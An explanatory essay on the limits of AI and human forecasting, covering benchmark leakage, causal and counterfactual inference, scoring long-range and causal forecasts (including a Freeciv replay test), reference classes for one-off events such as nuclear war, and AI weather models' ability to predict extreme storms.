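Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. AIA Forecaster's developers reported that their system had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters, and found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If the answers to 3% of the questions had leaked, a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would have beaten them by about the same margin.

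Testing whether AI can forecast 2026 from 2001 requires a model trained on nothing later than 2001, which rules out every leading model. Levine and colleagues' pre-1931 model could in principle make forecasts for 1956, which researchers could score immediately, but facts from after 1930 leaked into its training data. A good result from a stronger version without this leakage would be the most direct evidence yet on whether AI can forecast over decades.

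However, the years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five separate 25-year periods. If questions within a period again have a correlation of 0.1, all five periods together provide at most as much information as 50 independent questions. That would be enough to identify a poor forecaster but not quite enough to tell our 80% forecaster from the 90% one. To keep hindsight from influencing the selection, the questions should either have been asked at the time or come from a mechanical rule, such as asking about every country on a list. Tetlock's questions from 1988 and 1997 would be a good start.

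### When everyone misses in the same direction

Even over short periods, the best forecasters have misjudged AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. By November there was a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI.

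A forecast of 5% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. One such result doesn't show that the forecasters were poorly calibrated, since about one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen. If a rival had forecast 50%, the outcome would favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of 10, which is substantial but not overwhelming evidence.

The repetition is more troubling, because Alexander describes errors that keep falling on the same side, and errors from bad luck should fall on both. He says some experts doubt there is a real problem. Not every forecast has been far off. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend on its own benchmark to predict that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, and it announced probable parity in July.

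If the bias is real, it will also affect other long-range forecasts. Earnings in 2061 depend heavily on what machines can do by then, and so do growth, medicine and war over the same period. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will progress could be well calibrated on next season's elections and oil prices and still be wrong about most of what matters in 2061 because of that one error. Adding more forecasters with the same bias would not help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them.

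### Scores that need no outcome

Some questions will resolve too late for anyone to collect a reward, and others may never resolve. Researchers have proposed several ways of scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Each method rewards something that often accompanies accuracy but can occur without it.

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers with each other. Suppose an AI puts the risk of some disaster at 2% a year and at 20% over 25 years. If the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, the risk over 25 years is

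1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁵ = 40%

At least one answer must be wrong. The AI could raise the second to 40%, or lower the first to about 0.9% a year, and either change would satisfy the check. Consistency checks are good at revealing careless forecasters, and AI can run thousands of them with little effort. But a forecaster whose answers are all wrong still passes if those answers are consistent with each other. Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists, who were more accurate, also came closest to this rule for adding up risks, but the link between specialist knowledge and consistency was not statistically significant.

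Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. The organisers split them into two panels that can't communicate, and score each person in the first panel by the distance from the second panel's median answer. If forecasters expect the other panel to be competent and honest, their best guess at its answer is usually their own honest estimate. But a forecaster who knows more than the rest can score better by hiding it. If she believes an event has a 60% chance but expects the other panel to say 80%, she would expect a penalty of 0.04 on the Brier scale for answering 60% and none for answering 80%. The method is especially risky with AI, because two panels made up of copies of one model would agree almost perfectly whether or not the model was right.

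A self-resolving market pays traders according to its own later prices instead of the outcome. In one version, the market closes at a random moment and the last forecast is used to score the earlier ones. Traders can profit by contributing information that later traders will find convincing, but also by anticipating a mistake that later traders will share. If everybody relies on the same faulty record, as the AI agents did when they accepted a chemically impossible material, the price will settle on the wrong answer and the market will pay the traders who predicted it.

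Organisers can test all three methods on questions that do resolve, by checking whether the people or systems each method favours also get good Brier scores. The test is worth running, but it covers only short-range questions, and applying the result to long-range ones again assumes that short-range results carry over.

Another option is to ask the AI about related outcomes that will be known sooner. An AI that forecasts Californian earnings in 2061 could also forecast graduation and earnings at 25 for the first children from the smaller 2012 programme. Their graduation records are due about now, and their earnings at 25 will be known around 2032. These forecasts could be Brier-scored against real outcomes, and they concern the same kind of programme and the same chain of causes. Good scores wouldn't guarantee that the AI can predict how earnings at 25 lead to earnings at 40. But if its 2032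 forecast were badly wrong, the state would have reason, 29 years early, not to rely on the one for 2061.

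## Can AI establish what would have happened otherwise?

Tax records in 2061 will show what Californians who were four in 2025 earn at 40, but not what they would have earned without transitional kindergarten. A claim about what they would have earned is counterfactual, meaning that it is about what would have happened if something had been different.

### One pupil, one outcome

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, uses the example of a fourth-grader who can spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Let Y₁ be the pupil's test score after the new programme and Y₀ the score after the standard one. The effect of the new programme on that pupil is

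effect = Y₁ − Y₀

Nobody can observe both scores for the same pupil. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways around it.

The statistical approach is to estimate the average effect across many pupils instead of the effect on a single pupil. A randomised trial does this by comparing the two groups' average scores. But Holland warns that if the effect varies a lot from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the person we care about, however carefully we estimate it.

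The scientific way is to assume that two cases are alike. When I flick a switch and the light comes on, I conclude that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. This assumes that the lamp behaves the same way at both moments and that leaving it off earlier did not change it. Both assumptions are plausible for a lamp that hasn't been flickering by itself, but they fail for the fourth-grader, because a year of arithmetic permanently changes a pupil.

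### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

| Level | Example | What addresses it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | Do people who take aspirin have fewer headaches afterwards? | Records of what people did and how they fared |
| Intervention (doing) | Would giving people aspirin cure their headaches? | A randomised trial, for the average person |
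| Counterfactual (imagining) | My headache went away after an aspirin. Would it have gone anyway? | No observation |

Questions about what happened, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened otherwise can have sharply different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example. Among patients who took a certain drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug helps some patients and kills others, and doctors had mostly given it to those it would help. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken it.

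Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every possible set of causal mechanisms, some other set would produce exactly the same data at one level but different answers at the level above. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost every" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Another of their examples shows how this happens. In one world, a drug does nothing and half of all patients recover by luck. In another, half of all patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. A randomised trial gives the same result in both worlds, with 50% recovering in each group. Suppose a patient took the drug and died. In the first world he would have died anyway, and in the second he would have lived without it. The trial provides no evidence for one answer over the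 other, because its result is equally likely in both worlds (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The theorem would apply to any AI, however capable. Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more data from the lower level nor more computing can fill the gap. But they also say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. It implies only that some higher-level questions stay open, and researchers can often answer a particular question by adding assumptions about the mechanisms.

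Nature doesn't draw its mechanisms at random, so a result about almost all possible mechanisms may tell us little about real ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version that uses a different definition of a negligible set of exceptions and reaches a similar conclusion. Real mechanisms could still be among the exceptions, but to claim that they are is to make an assumption about mechanisms, which is what the theorem shows we need.

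### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it, in a trial so large and well run that we can ignore chance and error. The trial still doesn't establish what share of patients recover only because of the drug. That share may not be 30%, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Every patient belongs to one of four types. Let a be the share who recover either way, b the share who recover only with the drug, h the share who recover only without it, and n the share who never recover. The trial tells us that

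a + b = 70%

a + h = 40%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b = 30% + h. Since h can't be negative, b is at least 30%. For the upper end, 60% of patients don't recover without the drug, and everyone in group b is among them, so b is at most 60%. Both extremes fit the trial perfectly:

| Type of patient | If the drug harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way (a) | 40% | 10% |
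| Recovers only with the drug (b) | 30% | 60% |
| Recovers only without it (h) | 0% | 30% |
| Never recovers (n) | 30% | 0% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₁ is the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ the rate without it, then

the larger of 0 and p₁ − p₀ ≤ b ≤ the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀

These bounds are provably sharp, so nobody can tighten them without other data or stronger assumptions. Enrolling more patients would only confirm the 70% and the 40%.

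Doctors and patients may care more about this range than the average. If a trial patient took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it is b divided by 70%, which lies between 43% and 86%. So we can't tell from the trial whether the drug was more likely than not the reason for the recovery.

Several things narrow the range. One is a record of the patients' characteristics, and *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives the narrower bounds that such records allow. Suppose half the patients are men, of whom 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. The other half are women, of whom 50% recover with it and none without it. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%, but applying the formula to each group gives between 10% and 20% for men and exactly 50% for women. The overall share therefore lies between 30% and 35%.

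Another is data on similar patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Suppose 90% of them recover, perhaps because people can tell early on whether the drug agrees with them. Then at most 10% of patients can be in group n, who never recover. Groups b and n together make up the 60% who fail to recover without the drug, so b must be at least 50%. Combining the two datasets narrows the range for b to between 50% and 60%, which neither could do alone.

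If we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, h is 0 and b is exactly 30%. This assumption usually has to come from medical knowledge, although data can sometimes refute it. If the drug harmed nobody, at most 70% of patients could recover, no matter which of them took it, so a 90% recovery rate among patients who chose for themselves would show that the assumption is wrong. Weaker assumptions can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which.

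For a condition that keeps returning, such as migraine, doctors can also give the drug on some occasions and withhold it on others. They rely on the same assumptions as the person with the light switch, that the patient responds the same way each time and that earlier doses have no lasting effect.

AI could help with each of these. It could search medical records for characteristics that divide patients as sharply as sex does in the example, find suitable data on people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, or read the pharmacology to judge whether the drug could plausibly do harm.

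### California without its tobacco law

Sometimes only one place adopts a policy, so there are no groups to average over. In November 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales then fell, but they had already been falling. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated what would have happened without the law by combining data from other states into a stand-in for California.

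They first removed the states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises, which left 38. They then used a computer to find a weighted mixture of these that resembled pre-law California in cigarette sales, cigarette prices, beer consumption and the share of young people. The mixture was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut.

In 1988, Californians bought 90.1 cigarette packs per person and the synthetic California 91.6, while the average for the 38 states was 114.2. By 2000, the real California was buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the synthetic one. The average gap from 1989 to 2000 was almost 20 packs, a drop of about 25%. Mendez (2026), in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, repeated the analysis and got an average gap of 19.0 packs.

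We can read that gap as the effect of the law only if we assume that the mixture would have kept tracking California if the law had not passed. Nobody can check this directly, but the match over the 19 years before the law makes it more plausible, because places that respond differently to hidden influences are unlikely to stay so close for so long.

We also have to assume that the law did not change smoking in the comparison states. If hostility to smoking spread from California to Utah, the gap would understate the effect. Smuggling into California could make the gap overstate the effect, because the sales figures come from tax records and miss smuggled packs. Abadie and colleagues argue that smuggling would have had to increase massively to explain a gap this large.

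Abadie and colleagues tested the method with placebos, pretending that each of the 38 other states in turn had passed the law. They built a synthetic version of each state and looked for a gap after 1988. If large gaps were common in states without the law, California's would mean little. Some states can't be matched even before 1988. No mixture of other states could equal New Hampshire's sales, for example, because they were the highest. The researchers therefore divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of any state. If all 39 states were equally likely to rank first by chance, California would do so one time in 39, or 2.6% of the time.

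Placebo tests show how often the method finds a large gap where there was no law. They can't detect a separate event that affected only California. If a local health scare, rather than the law, had led Californians to smoke less in 1989, the gap and all 38 placebo results would have been the same. Researchers need to know the state's history to rule out such events, and an AI that could read every Californian newspaper from those years would be good at looking for them.

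### If the Democrats win

People who want to know the effect of a decision often ask a forecaster what will happen if someone makes it. That question has two meanings. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome Y if we learn that X happens, written P(Y|X). A causal forecast gives the probability of Y if we make X happen, written P(Y|do(X)).

Alexander uses an American election as an example. Someone in 2025 wants to know whether a Democratic win in 2026 would hurt the economy in 2027. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the economy has a 50% chance of being in trouble before the vote. If it is in trouble, voters blame the Republican president and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning. If it isn't, they have a 20% chance. An economy in trouble has a 70% chance of being bad in 2027 and a healthy one has a 20% chance, whoever wins. Then

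P(bad economy | Democrats win) = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

P(bad economy | Republicans win) = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

Both conditional forecasts are correct, because a Democratic win is a sign that the economy was already in trouble. The causal forecast is 45% for either party, since the winner makes no difference. If a coin toss decided elections, the two kinds of forecast would agree, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the economy.

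AI forecasts can mislead in the same way. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, reports that Claude Opus 5 put the risk of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if American legislators paused the training of advanced AI models before the end of 2026, and at 8% if they didn't. The model explained that legislators would hardly ever agree to a pause unless some major shock had already happened. The difference therefore doesn't show that a pause would make disaster about eight times as likely.

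FutureSearch tries to solve this by limiting causal forecasts to decisions that one known person will make soon and can't easily reverse. That person supplies the background, and the AI answers as their adviser. This seems sensible for a charity choosing whether to fund a project, because its choice reveals little about the state of the world. But the company judges the method by whether the AI's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with outcomes.

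Alexander describes another approach, which is to ask for many conditional forecasts and combine them. In the election example, comparing only the cases in which the economy was already in trouble gives a forecast of 70% whoever wins, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI. The answer is still wrong if the list leaves out a variable that matters.

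AI matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but doesn't seem to on conditional ones. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. This is a limit of present systems and may well disappear.

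### Replaying a game

Scoring a causal forecast is harder than making one, because only one course of events ever happens. The institute's solution is Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe how it works:

1. The computer plays a game to turn 60 and saves it.
2. An AI forecaster reads a report on the state of the world and answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Komi civilisation, which has 19 cities, will have more than 25 by turn 240.
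3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing.
4. The forecaster answers again, this time knowing about the change.
5. The computer plays the altered game onwards, and the researchers score the answers against what happens in it.

The two changes tested were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games better when given information about the change. The average improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

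A separate trial with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the original questions and about the same, 0.165, when a condition that changed nothing was added. With the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than answering 50% to everything. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", though it was evidently responding badly. They call these tests demonstrations, and all the models are well behind the best of late 2026.

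What a replay can show also depends on whether it reuses the original game's random numbers. If it does, comparing the two games shows what would have happened in that particular game, which is Pearl's third level. If the replay uses new random numbers, some of the difference is due to luck, so researchers need many replays to find out how the change affects the probabilities. Lee and colleagues suggest running many replays as a next step.

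American intelligence agencies have faced the same problem with people. Their research arm, IARPA, ran a programme called FOCUS to improve counterfactual forecasting. Hundreds of participants predicted outcomes in complex simulations.

Success in Freeciv would show that an AI can tell a conditional question from a causal one and work out the consequences of a change. Alexander points out that, although the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between an AI's ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in the game and in the real world. There is some evidence that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over, since scores in the game had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world data questions across 30 models. Nobody has shown that skill at causal forecasting carries over too.

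Correctly predicting the effect of a change in Freeciv would not show that the AI knows how real societies work. Freeciv's fixed, published rules determine what becoming a republic does for a civilisation, and its computer opponents follow those rules. Nobody has such rules for a real country. Failure would be more informative, because an AI that can't predict the effect of a change when the rules are public is unlikely to do so when they are unknown.

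Randomised experiments are a better test for real-world use because they measure average effects in actual people. GPT-4 predicted the treatment effects in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions ranked the effects well but exaggerated their size. Such experiments can't test claims about the effect on a single person, though.

### Courts and historians

Courts regularly decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's negligence, and historians explain wars and revolutions without a control group. One could therefore argue that we can judge what would have happened otherwise well enough from known mechanisms, and that the theorem matters only to people who refuse to use that knowledge.

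Bareinboim and colleagues accept that where scientists have worked out the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics or parts of molecular biology, anyone can calculate what would have happened otherwise. For example, an engineer can work out whether a collapsed bridge would have held with thicker bolts. AI could make such calculations easier and more thorough.

Statistics alone can also be enough when the outcome hardly ever happens without the cause. Tian and Pearl show that if exposed and unexposed people are otherwise comparable, then

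probability that the cause made the difference ≥ 1 − p₀/p₁

where p₁ and p₀ are now the rates of the outcome with and without the cause. Almost nobody survives a fall from an aeroplane without a parachute, so p₀ is close to 0 and we can be practically certain that a skydiver who landed safely would otherwise have died. Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of a disease, because the formula then gives a probability of 50% or more. The rule is cautious, since the true probability may be higher. In the drug example the ratio of the rates is only 1.75, so the drug would fail this test even though it might be responsible for 86% of recoveries among those who took it.

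Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit shows how far wrong a court could go by relying on a randomised trial alone. A man dies after choosing to take a painkiller. In the randomised trial, 16 patients per 1,000 died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of only 12.5% that the drug killed him. But records also exist for 2,000 patients who chose for themselves. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 28 died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The deaths among people who avoided the drug account for all 28, so none of the people who took it would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among its users, including the man's. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data would rarely give such a clear answer, but an AI that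 routinely looked for such records could change some verdicts.

Knowing the mechanisms settles much less when the chain of causes is long and passes through many people's decisions. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. If his pistol had jammed, the archduke would very probably have lived through the afternoon. But whether Europe would have avoided a general war depended on what several governments would have decided over the following weeks and years. Historians know a great deal about those governments, but the documents fit more than one answer. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes counterfactual history as the elusive control group in policy debates.

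A verdict also settles a dispute even if it is wrong. Usually nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so judges can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. IARPA reports that when analysts review a past failure and recommend methods based on experience, those recommendations are generally ineffective. An AI trained on verdicts and histories would learn which counterfactuals people found convincing, but would have no record of which were true.

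The case of the Perry Preschool pupils is more like that of Europe in 1914 than that of the skydiver. Many people earn a decent living at 40 without having gone to preschool, and schools, employers, illnesses and marriages between the ages of four and 40 also affect what a person earns. An AI that read one pupil's whole file could estimate what people like him earn without preschool, but it could not find out whether he himself would have done well without it.

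## What can be known about an event that happens only once?

Historians can't rerun the summer of 1914, and forecasters have the same difficulty with future events. Someone who says there is a 2% chance of nuclear war in the next ten years has put a number on an event that has no close repetitions to count.

### What a 2% chance of nuclear war could mean

On the frequency reading, an event's probability is the share of cases in a series in which it occurs. This works for dice and car accidents, but the next ten years will happen only once. We could imagine a hundred worlds like ours, two of which have a war, but we cannot observe those worlds to count the wars.

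On the propensity reading, 2% describes how strongly the present situation tends to produce a war, much as a loaded die tends to land on six, so the number is a fact about a single case. *The propensity theory* (2007) describes two problems with this reading. The first, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that tendencies run from causes to effects, while probabilities can also run from effects to causes. We can ask how probable it is that a war, if one came, would have started with a false alarm, but a war has no tendency to produce an earlier false alarm. The second problem is choosing a reference class, the group of cases we treat as similar.

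On the degree-of-belief reading, 2% is how strongly a person expects a war. That person might pay at most 2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if war comes. Forecasters mostly use this reading because it makes sense for one-off events, but a single outcome can hardly test the number. If one forecaster says 2%, another says 10%, and ten years pass without a war, the first gave that outcome a probability of 98% and the second 90%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 in favour of the first, so we would have to judge both forecasters by their calibration on other questions.

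### Which cases count as similar?

The estimated chance of nuclear war within a decade depends heavily on which past decades we count. The table uses complete decades up to the 2010s.

| Reference class | Decades | Decades with the event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades since 1900, counting the start of a world war | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Decades since 1940, counting the use of nuclear weapons in war | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
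| Decades since 1950, counting the use of nuclear weapons in war | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Each choice has some merit. A world war today would probably involve nuclear weapons, but both world wars began before anyone had them. The second class includes Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed when no other country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The third class leaves out the 1940s for that reason, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from it that the risk is zero.

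Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other readings of probability have this problem as well, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for the frequency reading alone. He objects that the versions that seem to avoid it, such as those that let people hold any beliefs consistent with each other, leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide to action. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. That seems right, because a forecaster who calls the 2% a degree of belief still has to decide which row of the table to use.

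AI can help when there are many cases to predict, but with nuclear war there is only one. An insurer with a million drivers can try thousands of ways of grouping them and keep those whose predictions hold up the following year. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem of choosing the right group across many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

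### What an empty record shows

Even a record with no events sets a limit on how frequent they can be. Let p be the probability of the event in one year and n the number of years on record. If the years are independent and p stays the same, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

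The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the limit, a record with no events would occur less than one time in twenty.

Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for about 80 years. The 95% upper limit on the yearly probability is therefore 3/80, or about 4%, which compounds to roughly 31% over ten years. Forecasts of 2% and 30% for the decade both fit the record. To bring the upper limit down to 2% a decade, we would need about 1,500 years without a nuclear war.

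The 80 years without a war do provide some evidence. The probability of going that long without one is 85% if the risk is 2% a decade and 17% if it is 20%, a likelihood ratio of 5. But the ratio between risks of 2% and 5% a decade is only 1.3.

All of this assumes that every year carries the same independent risk, which is false. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from one to nine, and the danger is probably concentrated in a few crises. Suppose 79 of the 80 years each had a risk of 0.1%, and 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, had a risk of 30%. The average is about 0.5% a year, which suggests a risk of about 5% over the next ten years. But if those years include two crises as dangerous as the one in 1962, the risk is 51%, and if they include none, it is 1%. We could not work out from the empty record which kind of decade to expect.

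### Past events leave traces

Past events are often easier to study, even if they happened only once. Cleland (2002), a philosopher of science, discusses the hypothesis that an asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs. Such an impact leaves many different traces, and a few of them are enough to identify it. Geologists have found a worldwide layer rich in iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust, as well as grains of quartz with shock marks and a huge crater in Mexico.

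Cleland bases her argument on a difference between inferring past events and predicting future ones. In *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, on the teaching site SERC, she explains that most events leave more than enough effects to show that they happened, but are rarely the whole cause of what follows. For example, a few charred beams show that a house burned down, but a lit match doesn't guarantee that a house will burn. Historical scientists therefore look for what she calls a smoking gun, a trace that makes one hypothesis a better explanation of the total evidence than its rivals.

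The philosopher Derek Turner replies that natural processes also destroy traces. Wind and water wear rock away, bodies decay, and the Earth's plates carry old seabed down into the mantle. An event that had many effects may still have left too few traces for anyone to find today. In *Historical geology* (Turner, 2013), he accepts that much of the field works as Cleland describes, but adds that some important research does not involve looking for a smoking gun.

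How much can be learned about a past event varies from case to case. The colour of dinosaurs long seemed lost because soft tissue rarely fossilises, but in 2010 palaeontologists worked out the colours of some feathered species from tiny pigment structures in fossil feathers. The method doesn't work for the many species known only from bones. AI can make faint traces readable, as it did with the Herculaneum scrolls, but it can't recover a trace that no longer exists.

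### How life could have begun and how it did begin

Life began more than 3.5 billion years ago, and hardly any rock of that age survives. Chemists have therefore tried to recreate possible steps in life's origin. In 1953 Stanley Miller passed sparks through methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water vapour, and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Others have since made building blocks of RNA, a relative of DNA, from simple ingredients.

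These experiments show that a step could have happened in a particular way. They are strong evidence against the claim that the step was impossible, but they don't show that it did happen that way. If one recipe works in warm ponds and another works equally well near hot vents on the sea floor, their success gives little or no reason to prefer either location (the likelihood ratio is about 1). An automated laboratory might add fifty more candidate recipes.

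To show what did happen, we need a trace of it, and living cells contain a few. Every cell makes proteins with a structure called the ribosome, and the part that joins amino acids is made of RNA. This is more probable if RNA came before proteins than if proteins came first. It does little to show whether life began in ponds or at hydrothermal vents.

We also can't infer much about how often life begins from the one origin we know of. Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where life began, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Discovering that life began independently on Mars would be far more informative.

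### Breaking a future event into steps

A future event hasn't left any traces, but the steps that would lead to it may have happened before and left records. Nuclear war, for example, could start with a false alarm. In 1979 a training tape made American screens show a Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles.

Suppose there are three serious false alarms in a decade, 5% of them reach a leader as an apparently real attack, and a leader who receives such a warning launches missiles 10% of the time. The risk of war from this cause is then

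3 × 5% × 10% = 1.5% per decade

This is more informative than the empty record because researchers can investigate each number separately. Engineers use the same approach for reactor accidents, and safety researchers could use it for the first deployment of a very capable AI. But two kinds of error can make the total far too low.

One mistake is to omit a path to the event. A nuclear war could also grow out of a conventional war or follow a deliberate first strike. If those paths add 3 percentage points, the estimate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. AI could read accident reports and military histories to look for paths that the analysts missed, but it can't show that the list is complete.

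The other mistake is to treat steps as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes during a crisis, when officers and leaders are readier to believe in an attack. The chance that an alarm is reported to a leader as real is then 32% in a crisis and 2% otherwise, and the chance that the leader then launches is 55% in a crisis and 5% otherwise. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but the risk per decade rises from 1.5% to about 5.5%. Similarly, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have made that look almost impossible.

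Some steps have no record either. Researchers can count false alarms, but no leader has ever launched nuclear missiles in response to one, so the 10% figure for that step is a guess.

### Hiding the strongest storms

Weather scientists can test methods for predicting unprecedented events more directly, by withholding records of extreme events that did happen. These tests have practical value because engineers design drains for the "100-year storm", an amount of rain that any given year has a 1% chance of exceeding. When American officials updated the figures for Texas in 2018 to include Hurricane Harvey, the 24-hour rainfall estimate for a 100-year storm around Houston rose by more than 3 inches, to about what earlier maps had given for a 500-year storm (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*).

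Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied storms that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, five times on each of five selections of global weather records from 1979 to 2015. They tested all 25 models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that they classed as Category 5, the strongest category. Each storm's central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), and a lower pressure means a stronger storm.

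| What the training data left out | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good |
| Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3 to 5 | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific | Some skill for storms there |
| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Some skill for storms there |

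The models that had seen only weaker cyclones did not extrapolate to stronger ones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts began with the storm weakening, but its winds actually rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Even when the researchers started the forecast from an already strong storm, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the levels in their training data, and nothing in any of the forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

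Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. All the versions had similar accuracy for everyday weather around the world, and the models trained without strong cyclones also did well on weak ones. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the models trained on the full data.

The regional tests were more encouraging. Models trained on strong cyclones from other oceans, but none from the Western Pacific, forecast that all 13 of the tested Pacific storms would intensify. On three of them, they did about as well as the models trained on the full data. Training on storms outside the tropics could not replace training on strong tropical cyclones, although many of those storms had equally low pressure. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

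This suggests choosing a reference class by cause when scientists understand the causes. A cyclone in another ocean belongs in the class because the same process drives it, whereas a storm with the same pressure but a different source of energy does not. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, also by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. The rainfall was about twice the region's maximum in the training data, yet two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned from similar events elsewhere.

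### Do newer weather models extrapolate?

FourCastNet is an older model, and later evidence is more favourable to AI. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They found that models based on physical equations still generally outperformed AI models on record-breaking events, but that almost all tests on such events had used AI models that give a single forecast.

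These models are at a disadvantage when they give a single forecast. Developers usually train them to minimise the squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 44°C, the forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 40°C. The model will therefore miss a record of 44°C even if it has learned that the record has a 50% chance of occurring. An ensemble avoids this by using a set of forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

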